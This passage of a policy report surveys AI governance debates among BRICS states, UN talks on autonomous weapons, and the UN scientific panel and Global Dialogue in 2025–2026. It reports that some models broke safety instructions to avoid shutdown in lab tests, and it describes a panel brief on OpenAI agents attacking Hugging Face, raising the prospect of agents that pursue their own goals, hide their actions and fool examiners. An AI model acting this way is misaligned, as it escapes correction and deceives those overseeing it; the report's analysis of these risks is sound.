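The leaders were much vaguer about safety. In the general declaration from the same summit, they said AI governance should "mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries" (quoted in TASS, *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations*, 2025). "Potential risks" could mean anything from an engineered epidemic to the use of a photographer's work without payment, so governments could cite the phrase whether they wanted to work on catastrophic harm or ignore it.

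The BRICS leaders were clearer about who should make the rules. MLex's *BRICS leaders call for global efforts for AI governance at Rio summit* (2025) quotes their call for global governance "with the United Nations at its core". All BRICS members can vote at the UN, whereas the G7 wrote the Hiroshima code without any of them. But the UN's nearly 200 member governments move slowly and rarely give it power to inspect anyone. The Guardian Nigeria's *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI* lists sovereignty, development and ethical responsibility as the principles the leaders wanted. A strong emphasis on sovereignty makes it harder to give inspectors the right to enter a member's data centres.

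*BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025) reports that the leaders also called for open-source AI and global sharing of technology. Here their position conflicts most directly with Western work on catastrophic harm, because once a developer publishes a model, anyone can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. But India's loss of access to Claude Mythos is a strong argument for openness, since no foreign government can switch off a model that a country has already downloaded. Openness makes most sense for models that testers have found unable to help with mass-casualty weapons, but most BRICS members cannot yet do such testing.

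### The 2026 summit and what the members share

At the next summit, in New Delhi in September 2026, the leaders promised to implement the Rio statement. Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) quotes their main sentence on AI, which mentions "safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability" and again "potential risks", but names none. The leaders also listed malicious software, cybercrime, disinformation, hate speech and deepfakes in a passage on digital threats in general. This list is more specific than the declaration from the AI summit in the same city seven months earlier.

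The BRICS countries also wanted a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) describes AI's role in plans for industry, energy grids and finance, and mentions yearly cyber exercises for the financial sector. These exercises are modest but would be useful in a real attack. Overall, the BRICS position barely changed, although the attack on Hugging Face had happened only two months before.

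Brazil, India, South Africa, Ethiopia and the other members accepted this wording, but that doesn't mean they share China's or Russia's reasons. China and Russia have long used "sovereignty" to defend state control of the internet, while Lula uses the idea mostly against rich companies. A member may also accept a sentence it dislikes to get another it wants, and readers can't tell from an agreed text who wrote what.

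National documents are better evidence of what each member fears. India's guidelines list loss of control as a risk. Brazil's senators voted to forbid social scoring and most live facial recognition, a ban that would be hard to reconcile with how Chinese police work. South Africa had not endorsed the AI summit's declaration in February, but this was probably not a rejection, since in September it joined the other leaders in congratulating India on the summit.

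### Latin America and the meaning of "AI safety"

Brazil's position cannot be taken as that of its neighbours, nor the BRICS position as Brazil's. At the Brookings webinar, Maia Levy Daniel said that "AI safety" may have no perfect Spanish translation. Spanish *seguridad* and Portuguese *segurança* both mean safety as well as security, so an official who hears the phrase may think of hackers, street crime or the armed forces before thinking of a model that deceives its testers. The emphasis on rights in Brazil's bill fits her account of the region's debate.

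Governments in the region have also issued joint declarations on AI ethics. In October 2023 around twenty of them adopted the Santiago Declaration at a meeting that Chile organised with UNESCO and the development bank CAF. They agreed to promote AI that respects human rights and began work on a regional council of governments. A second meeting, in Montevideo a year later, produced a roadmap for joint work. Neither text defines catastrophic harm or gives anyone the power to test a model.

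A regional testing centre would make sense for the same reasons as an African one, and two languages would cover most of the population. But it would need governments with similar aims, and at present they don't all want regulation. Argentina's government opposes regulating early, while Brazil's senators have passed a bill of 80 articles. The region's governments agree more easily on autonomous weapons, on which many want a binding treaty.

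## Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

In early September 2026, Brazil called for binding rules on autonomous weapons on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria did the same on behalf of African countries. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports both appeals and the opposition of a few states, including the United States and Russia. This is probably the clearest case in which developing countries want stricter rules on a grave AI harm than the main military powers will accept.

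An autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, such as the radar signal of an air-defence battery or the shape of a tank, and attacks if they match. The person who activated it may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone whose pilot chooses every target is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

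### How the harm could become catastrophic

One worry about autonomous weapons is that they could strike so often that even a low error rate would kill many civilians. As a hypothetical example, suppose a weapon's software misidentifies one target in a hundred. An army that makes ten strikes a day with it would hit a wrong target about every ten days. If the army no longer needed people to approve strikes and made a thousand a day, it would hit about ten wrong targets daily. If each mistake killed five civilians, 50 people would die every day without any single incident reaching California's threshold.

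Campaigners also worry that autonomous weapons will spread because they are fairly cheap to make. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could get them. For Nigeria or Haiti, that may be a more immediate danger than a war between great powers.

A third worry is escalation. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes a UN resolution that warns of an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. If two armies' autonomous weapons respond to each other within seconds, a mistaken strike could start a battle before either government knows what happened.

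There is little evidence so far that autonomous weapons have been used, so mass killing by them is still a prediction, as an engineered epidemic is. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that these drones had killed anyone. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) describes alarm about autonomous weapons in Sudan, Ukraine and the Middle East. Activists told the outlet that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widespread.

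### What a treaty would ban

Most supporters of a treaty want to ban weapons that work without meaningful human control and regulate other autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and those designed or used to attack people directly. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants largely the same rules.

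For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC has proposed limits on the types of target, on how long and over how large an area a weapon may operate, and on its use near civilians. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Under such rules, a ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles at sea could stay legal, but a drone that searches a town for anyone carrying a rifle could not.

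States have not agreed on a definition of "meaningful human control", so the line between these categories is hard to draw. An officer who has two seconds to veto each strike is technically in control, but probably can't check whether the man on the screen is a soldier or a farmer. A treaty would have to specify what the officer must know and how much time they need.

Opponents of a ban have two serious arguments. The first is that the laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Some governments add that accurate machines might kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. The second is that a ban would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could let a drone that once needed a pilot's approval attack by itself.

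Existing laws apply to autonomous weapons, but each army judges whether its own weapons comply. Verification is the harder problem, and a treaty would probably have to rely partly on records of how armies test and use their weapons. Even so, a clear ban could discourage exports and make it easier to prosecute commanders.

### Three regional declarations

In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries endorsed the Belén Communiqué at a conference in Costa Rica. They called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, and for people to keep meaningful control over the use of force.

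The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted its own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September. Its members likewise agreed to pursue a binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Smuggled guns already cause much of the region's violence, so Caribbean governments have good reason to worry about weapons that spread easily.

West African states followed in April 2024 with the Freetown Communiqué, which they adopted at a conference in Sierra Leone held under the regional bloc ECOWAS. They too called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument and for meaningful human control.

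Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, later gave a historical reason for concern. He told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that gunpowder had "decimated Africans in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Algeria's foreign minister added that Africa refused to be a "lab rat" for such technologies.

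Most of the signatories don't build these weapons, so they would give up little under a ban. This is less true of Brazil, which has a substantial arms industry. The signatories also have few ways to defend themselves against such weapons, so they would benefit more than most countries from a ban that others obeyed.

### The Geneva convention and the General Assembly

Governments have mostly negotiated on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, including the main military powers, but more than 60 UN members have not joined. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

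In November 2023, the parties agreed to meet for up to 20 days over the next two years and formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024) points out that this was not a mandate to negotiate a protocol. The experts agreed on a text in September 2026. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) says it defines the weapons and is a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

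Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, and no state has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions express opinion, and Computer Weekly notes that only the Security Council's resolutions are binding. Each autumn since 2023, states have voted on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. The table gives totals for both votes. The positions of individual states are from the committee vote.

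| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | UN report on states' views | Talks in New York open to all states | Finish the "elements" in Geneva, with a view to negotiations | Negotiate an instrument |
| Committee (for–against–abstaining) | 164–5–8 | 161–3–13 | 156–5–8 | 163–5–9 |
| Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) | 152–4–11 | 166–3–15 | 164–6–7 | Not yet held in late November |
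| India | Against | Abstained | Not against | Not against |
| Pakistan | For | For | For | Probably for |
| Brazil | For | For | For | Probably for |
| South Africa | For | For | For | Probably for |
| United States | For | For | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

"Not against" means India was not among the opponents but may have voted in favour, abstained or stayed away. For 2026, Excélsior names all five opponents (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus) but only three of the nine states that abstained. Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa are listed as "probably for" because they backed the earlier resolutions and Brazil was leading the call for a treaty.

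Small changes in the vote totals mean little. The number of states in favor rose from 161 to 166 between two votes in 2024 because five states, including Botswana and Grenada, recorded a "yes" only in the second, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Successive resolutions asked for more, while support stayed about the same. The 2023 resolution only asked the Secretary-General to collect views and report by September 2024, according to SGI's *Adoption of UN resolution marks a historic milestone*. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports that the next one opened the talks to all states for the first time. By October 2026, 163 states wanted negotiations. But the United States had moved from support to opposition in 2025, and a few large producers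 would make most of the new weapons.

### The review conference of November 2026

The Convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Brazil, Mexico and Panama had joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in proposing negotiations on binding rules. The United States had suggested a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted a treaty within a year.

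The parties compromised on two years of further expert work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the conference president, Julien Thöni, as saying that the parties settled on "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate". The experts must reach consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block a binding text.

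The conference missed the UN's 2026 target. Secretary-General António Guterres joined the ICRC's president in calling for new law in October 2023, and Stop Killer Robots quotes his request for states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument". But CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* describes 2026 as a deadline for starting negotiations. Governments missed that easier target too, since the new mandate does not commit them to negotiating a treaty.

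Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement" because a binding instrument remains possible. Her view has some merit, since states have moved from discussing elements of an instrument to drafting one. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian article that relays the Guardian's reporting, describes Russia as leading the opposition and obstructing the talks from the first day, while American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept. China and Iran were at least open to a new protocol, but Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. Countries that build advanced weapons are more likely to resist a treaty, wherever they are, so the dispute doesn't divide neatly between the West and everyone else.

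The exclusion of states outside the Convention also caused anger. On the last day, Egypt's delegates shouted at the conference president. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Egypt had voted for the first resolution three years earlier and told the General Assembly's committee that an algorithm must not have full control over killing.

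The 163 states could avoid the consensus rule by writing a treaty without the opponents, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2008. But the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Brazil never joined that treaty. A similar treaty might stigmatise autonomous weapons and limit their spread among its members, though it would not directly restrain the armies most likely to use them.

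### Why India and Pakistan disagree

India has taken part in the Geneva talks for years, and an Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the expert group in 2017 and 2018. But Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) names India among the military powers that repeatedly blocked treaty negotiations there. This is a campaigner's judgement, since Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots.

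India gives two main reasons for its official position. It considers a binding treaty premature while states lack a common understanding of what these weapons are, and it wants to keep the discussion in the Convention, which includes the main military powers. It opposed the 2023 resolution partly because the resolution could create a parallel process. India also has a veto in the Convention, which it would not have in a General Assembly vote.

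Indian diplomats make similar arguments about other weapons. In November 2026, a Pakistani-backed resolution on regional control of conventional arms received 180 votes in favour, and only India and Israel voted against it. Mint's *Why did India and Israel oppose Pakistan-backed arms control resolution at UN?* quotes India's representative, Anmol Sher Bedi, as saying that security concerns "extend beyond narrowly defined regions and subregions". He also objected to repeating work that a UN body had already finished.

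That vote helps explain India's caution, although it did not concern AI. India has to plan for China as well as Pakistan, and a treaty that China stayed out of could leave India at a disadvantage. India's AI guidelines nevertheless list lethal autonomous weapons as a national security risk, so the government may both fear these weapons and want to own them.

Pakistan called for a ban as early as 2013 and proposed a treaty to the Geneva experts in 2023. Its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, repeated the main demand in the Security Council in September 2025, saying that military applications of AI without "meaningful human control" should be prohibited (Arab News, *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI*, 2025). He also argued that AI makes wars politically easier to start and leaves less time for diplomacy.

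Pakistan also has a strategic interest in a treaty. India's military budget was more than eight times Pakistan's in 2024, so India can better afford a race in autonomous weapons. Asif's argument may still be right, because missiles can travel between the two countries in minutes and even a short delay may give leaders a chance to discover a mistake.

Asif told the Security Council that this danger had already appeared in the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. He claimed that, for the first time, autonomous munitions and high-speed cruise missiles "were used by one nuclear armed State against another". He was evidently accusing India. The Express Tribune (2025), a Pakistani newspaper, wrote more cautiously that the weapons were "reportedly" used.

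The claim comes from one side of the conflict and does not settle the most important question, whether a person approved the attack. Some munitions circle over an area and can either wait for an operator's approval or attack by themselves, so evidence that an army used one does not show which mode it was in. Anews similarly notes that public information about current wars often does not establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. The cruise missiles Asif mentioned may not have used AI at all.

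India and Pakistan are closer on nuclear weapons than their dispute suggests. In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems that demanded continued human control and oversight. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to a United Nations account. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution, but India and Pakistan did not.

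### Military use in Western AI laws

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company operates them. A system that also has civilian uses can still fall under the Act. If an army buys a general-purpose model that the developer also sells to the public in Europe, the developer probably keeps its ordinary duties under the Act, but the Act does not regulate how the army uses the model in a weapon.

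California's SB 53 has no general military exemption, and its exclusion for lawful federal activity does not cover foreign armed forces. Suppose a frontier model, without meaningful oversight, directs a foreign army's drone swarm in an attack that kills sixty civilians. This could fit the law's definition of catastrophic risk if the killings would be murder had a person committed them, but the same model's use in a lawful American operation would be excluded.

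In practice, SB 53 would rarely apply to autonomous weapons, because a drone can recognise a vehicle with a small, specialised program far below the law's computing threshold.

AI legislation outside the West also contains military exemptions. South Korea's AI Basic Act and Brazil's AI bill both exempt AI used solely for defence. Some governments that make such exemptions also call for an international treaty on autonomous weapons.

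In the Act's recitals, European lawmakers justified their exemption on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. This makes sense because a civilian AI regulator is unlikely to have access to secret weapons, and a country that restricts only its own army may worry that its rivals won't follow. A developer's safety plan is no substitute for a treaty, which could put the same limits on both sides.

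But governments that rely on this argument should support a treaty. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement in Geneva, although the same article describes European states as supporting or open to a new protocol. Existing humanitarian law applies in the meantime, but it doesn't specifically ban weapons that select human targets on their own. The experts in Geneva have until 2028 to propose such a ban.

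## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

More than 60 UN members are outside the convention under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. Talks about civilian AI have left out even more. In 2024 the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, checked which countries had joined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and a G7 statement. The G7 members had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

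*Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN advisory body's report, put these "representation gaps" ahead of its other criticisms of global AI governance. It proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a global fund for AI. The UN has since created the panel and the dialogue.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) repeated the figure of 118 in July 2026 and credited it to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The figure is probably too high by now, because 90 countries have endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The count also leaves out the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. A government can count as having joined just by signing a finished text, the same as one that helped write it.

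### Forty members from 37 countries

The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, in a resolution adopted without a vote. The panel's job is to write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, with shorter briefs on new developments. Its members can present evidence relevant to policy but don't tell governments what to do. Their mandate excludes military AI, including autonomous weapons.

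Guterres drew up a shortlist of members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The earlier consensus had ended by then, with 117 states voting for the appointments and the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The table sorts the members by nationality into the UN's regional groups. The Western group includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye.

| Regional group | Panel members | Share of panel | Share of UN member states |
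|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 12% |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 37.5% | 15% |

Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America together have 22 of the panel's 40 seats, a larger share than they have in the network of safety institutes, where six of the ten members are Western. The Western group still has more than twice as many seats as it would if they were allocated in proportion to the number of states in each group.

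Nationality is also only a rough guide to where members work. Menna El-Assady counts as Egyptian but teaches at ETH Zurich, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel On AI Begins Work On Global Impact Study*. She wants public digital infrastructure for anyone who wants to develop AI. One would expect much the same view from a researcher in Cairo, though that researcher probably has less computing power.

Several members have already shaped their countries' or regions' approach to AI. Balaraman Ravindran chaired the committee behind India's AI guidelines, and Vukosi Marivate co-chairs the planned Global South AI Safety Report. The panel's chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist known for her work on disinformation.

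### Catastrophe and exclusion in one report

The panel published its preliminary report five months after the appointments. Its members warn that AI's capabilities are growing faster than the methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Novices could misuse AI for cyberattacks, biotechnology, fraud, disinformation or financial manipulation. People could also lose control of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. In laboratory tests, some models have already broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

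The misuse list is wider than the Western ones because it includes fraud as well as biotechnology. The panel's summary sets no threshold in deaths or money, so the scam centres in Myanmar might qualify if AI multiplied their revenue enough. A legislator who borrowed the list would have to decide how much fraud amounts to a catastrophe.

The panel gives at least as much space to harms that are already happening. It cites an estimate that people have turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries into sexual deepfakes. Few of the disasters that Western legislators had in mind would have so many victims, but these children would not count under California's definition because the images do not themselves kill or physically injure anyone.

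The panel explains why the same countries are exposed to both present and future harms, but it does not rank the two. It describes the Global South as "disproportionately vulnerable" to misuse because these countries have less capacity to withstand and limit the damage. Abungu and his co-authors made a similar argument in 2024. The panel also warns that safeguards may not fit local patterns of crime. A scam in East Africa, for example, might use a local language and mobile money.

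Much of this vulnerability comes from dependence. The United States hosts 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China hosts 15 percent. The leading developers decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to release, and no outside body verifies their thresholds in a standard way. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes that most states rely on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". On this view, the AI divide is a safety problem as well as an economic one.

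The panel is also more cautious than the BRICS leaders were about open models. It accepts their advantages, such as keeping sensitive data local, but notes that developers can't see how people use them. It wants to close the safety gap between open and closed models before open ones become capable enough to threaten national infrastructure, but it doesn't say that developers should stop publishing open models.

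One of its most useful ideas is the "evidence dilemma". Governments want evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. This is a problem for India's plan to classify risks from a record of past incidents. Waiting for evidence also gives priority to harms in rich, English-speaking countries, because most research on AI's effects comes from them. A welfare error in Telangana may have to hurt far more people than one in Texas before anyone publishes a study of it.

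### The brief on AI agents

In September 2026 the panel addressed loss of control, one of the dangers on the Western list. Its first thematic brief is about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio names three conditions for loss of control: an agent has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. He says all three were present in the incident.

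The panel's first explanation is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, which it could fix. The more serious possibility is that current training methods lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's explanation that a more capable system will usually make fewer errors caused by lack of knowledge, but may be more effective at pursuing a wrong goal. For example, better training helps a program that misreads receipts, but it may make an agent that has learned to fool its examiner better at doing so.

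On its web page for the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations. It reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with similar problems and leaves the choice to governments. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* nevertheless reported that the panel had "called" for adapted safeguards. That wording matches a statement by one panel member, Qinghua Lu, in the press release.

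The brief is also limited as evidence because the panel relied on disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the testing organisation METR, and other research, and did not investigate the incident itself. A panel without access to the companies' systems can't do much more.

The most important finding for countries without frontier developers may be that AI failures can cross borders and that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern. Loss of control can therefore harm a state that had no part in building or testing the system, and that state may be the last to learn the cause.

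### Doubts about the panel's independence

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), of Umeå University in Sweden, complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has not shown how it protects its independence. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not say how much they gave or on what conditions, and it has published no declarations of members' interests. The critics say explicitly that these omissions are not evidence of capture.

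They also asked whether governments could alter the findings, as they can when they approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. The September press release largely answers this by stating that the AI panel's findings need no UN review or approval. The question about donors is still open.

Their complaint about consensus is harder to answer. The panel's mandate is to record scientists' disagreements as well as their agreement, but its members published a text that they all broadly support. The panel has forty members from 37 countries, and the text might have shown whether those from Burkina Faso and Pakistan rank the dangers differently from those from Canada and Finland, but it doesn't. The panel also relies on evidence from AI developers, although it criticises governments' dependence on such evidence.

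Some compromise between expertise and political legitimacy is probably unavoidable. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and lose authority when the two are out of balance. If Western computer scientists filled every seat, the panel might know more about frontier models, but fewer governments would feel obliged to listen.

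### The first Global Dialogue

The panel wrote its report partly for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The United Nations says the dialogue is "not a regulatory or enforcement body". Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the dialogue's first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

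CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the AI divide, weak infrastructure and skills, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation as recurring themes in the co-chairs' account. Participants wanted developing countries to be able to build and govern AI as well as use it, and called for more money for computing, data and institutions. CADE does not list biological weapons or loss of control among the themes, but safety was on the programme, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

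The co-chairs had described the harms differently before the meeting. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Tammsaar said the worst case for developing countries is an AI divide that grows so fast they can never catch up. López described countries that still struggle with connectivity. In the same interviews, Bengio said science cannot guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa warned of an "information Armageddon" because fear and anger spread fastest online.

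Tammsaar's worst case, falling behind, is unlike anything in the Western definitions. It has no single incident and no death toll, but it might be irreversible, and irreversibility is one reason people call an epidemic or loss of control catastrophic. Unlike death, though, falling behind can sometimes be reversed. South Korea was very poor in the 1950s and now has its own AI safety institute.

It is much harder to tell where governments disagreed, because the co-chairs concentrated on "emerging areas of convergence", a format that tends to hide objections. Money was clearly one difficulty. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, demanded commitments with financing and measurable progress (South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026)). More fundamentally, the American government rejects any global governance of AI. Brookings' *A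 summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* places the Geneva meeting at a time when the two main AI powers were moving further apart.

The dialogue's next session is due in New York in May 2027. The UN also plans to review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel and the dialogue. Governments could use that review to strengthen or weaken the two bodies.

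### The Bridgetown summit

In November 2026 the government of Barbados and the UN hosted a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The panel contributed a paper on the value of testing AI in local languages. Marivate told the summit that models do much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, but that more than a thousand languages now have the basis to catch up (Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*).

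At the summit, Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him asking states to "begin discussions", while Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework ready within a year. It would cover independent evaluation of powerful systems and openness about serious incidents and near misses. He says he wants national rules that work together, not a single model for everyone.

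None of this is binding. In their closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, the hosts mainly urge governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* notes that the organisers never intended to produce a treaty. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide whether to pursue the framework.

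The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, was more specific. She thinks an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that governments should be able to require an emergency switch in any AI system they buy. A switch would help if a system the Barbadian government had bought misbehaved, but not if an agent attacked from a server abroad. Barbados would then have to rely on liability, and Meta's long fight over jurisdiction in Nairobi suggests how hard it would be to collect damages.

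A country of fewer than 300,000 people also has little bargaining power as a customer. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit by video that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security to get access to markets. That threat is more credible from France, which is part of the EU market. Caribbean governments could make their own version more credible by buying AI systems together.

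### Attendance and participation

CADE reports more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 60 ministers at the Geneva meeting. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries had never before taken part in an AI debate. This is the closest thing to an update of the 118 figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 118 figure counted countries that had not joined certain initiatives.

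In a tally of delegations, one diplomat with a prepared statement also counts the same as a team of thirty with engineers and lawyers. Small states often compensate for their smaller teams by pooling negotiators, as the 134 countries that Oweke represented did. Pooling gives them a say in the drafting, but one negotiator can't easily convey that Kenya is worried about content moderators and Barbados about its banks.

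Governments lack technical expertise more often than they lack a seat in these talks. The panel reports that most governments, including many in rich countries, don't have the technical knowledge to assess frontier models. The gap between rich and poor countries is wider in incident response. At Bridgetown, UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. If an AI agent breaks into a ministry in a country without a team, that country's diplomats may be unable to report it to the next dialogue because nobody at home knows what happened.

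WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-supported network for AI capacity building now has 27 centres in five regions. Participants at Bridgetown also proposed regional pools of processors that would give every country a basic level of computing power. These pools would suit AI testing, but they are only a proposal so far.

Most of this depends on funding. Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with about $3 billion in initial pledges. Berliner Zeitung reports that the Bridgetown text names no donors and contains no firm financial commitments, two years after the advisory body proposed a fund.

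Even a full $3 billion fund would be small by the industry's standards. The panel cites a projection that five American technology companies will make $770 billion in capital investments in 2026, or about $3 billion every day and a half. Divided equally among the 118 countries in the advisory body's count, the fund would provide roughly $25 million each. That could pay for a modest testing team and some rented computing in each country, which would be a large improvement for any country that has neither, but it would not make any of them a serious competitor in frontier AI.

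Researchers and campaigners can fill a few of the gaps, but they can't vote or sign a treaty for a government that didn't send an expert. *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Global Network Initiative, 2026) describes how the Global Network Initiative and an Indian law school's research centre brought together participants after the Geneva session, with strong representation from the Global Majority, to discuss what came next.

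### Universal forums and small groups

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes AI governance as developing on three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's new universal bodies. The three compete for officials' time, and a government that doubts one can say it prefers another.

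The best argument for small groups is that they include the states that matter most for frontier AI. The United States and China have 90 percent of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so a serious agreement between them on testing AI or pacing its development would do more to reduce the risks of engineered epidemics and loss of control than a declaration by the other 191 UN members. Small groups are also quicker. The G7 produced its code for developers of advanced AI within months in 2023, whereas the UN held its first dialogue 22 months after adopting the Global Digital Compact.

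Now that the panel exists, slowness is a weaker objection to it than to the dialogue. The panel's scientists wrote their first report in five months and published their brief on the Hugging Face attack about two months after the attack became public. Most of the delay came earlier, when governments were negotiating the panel's terms and choosing its members.

A stronger objection is that the UN can't bind anyone. No state has to act on the panel's findings, and the American official Michael Kratsios warned in September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Berliner Zeitung found no sign that the United States or China had committed to the Bridgetown appeal. A universal framework without them would cover very few frontier developers.

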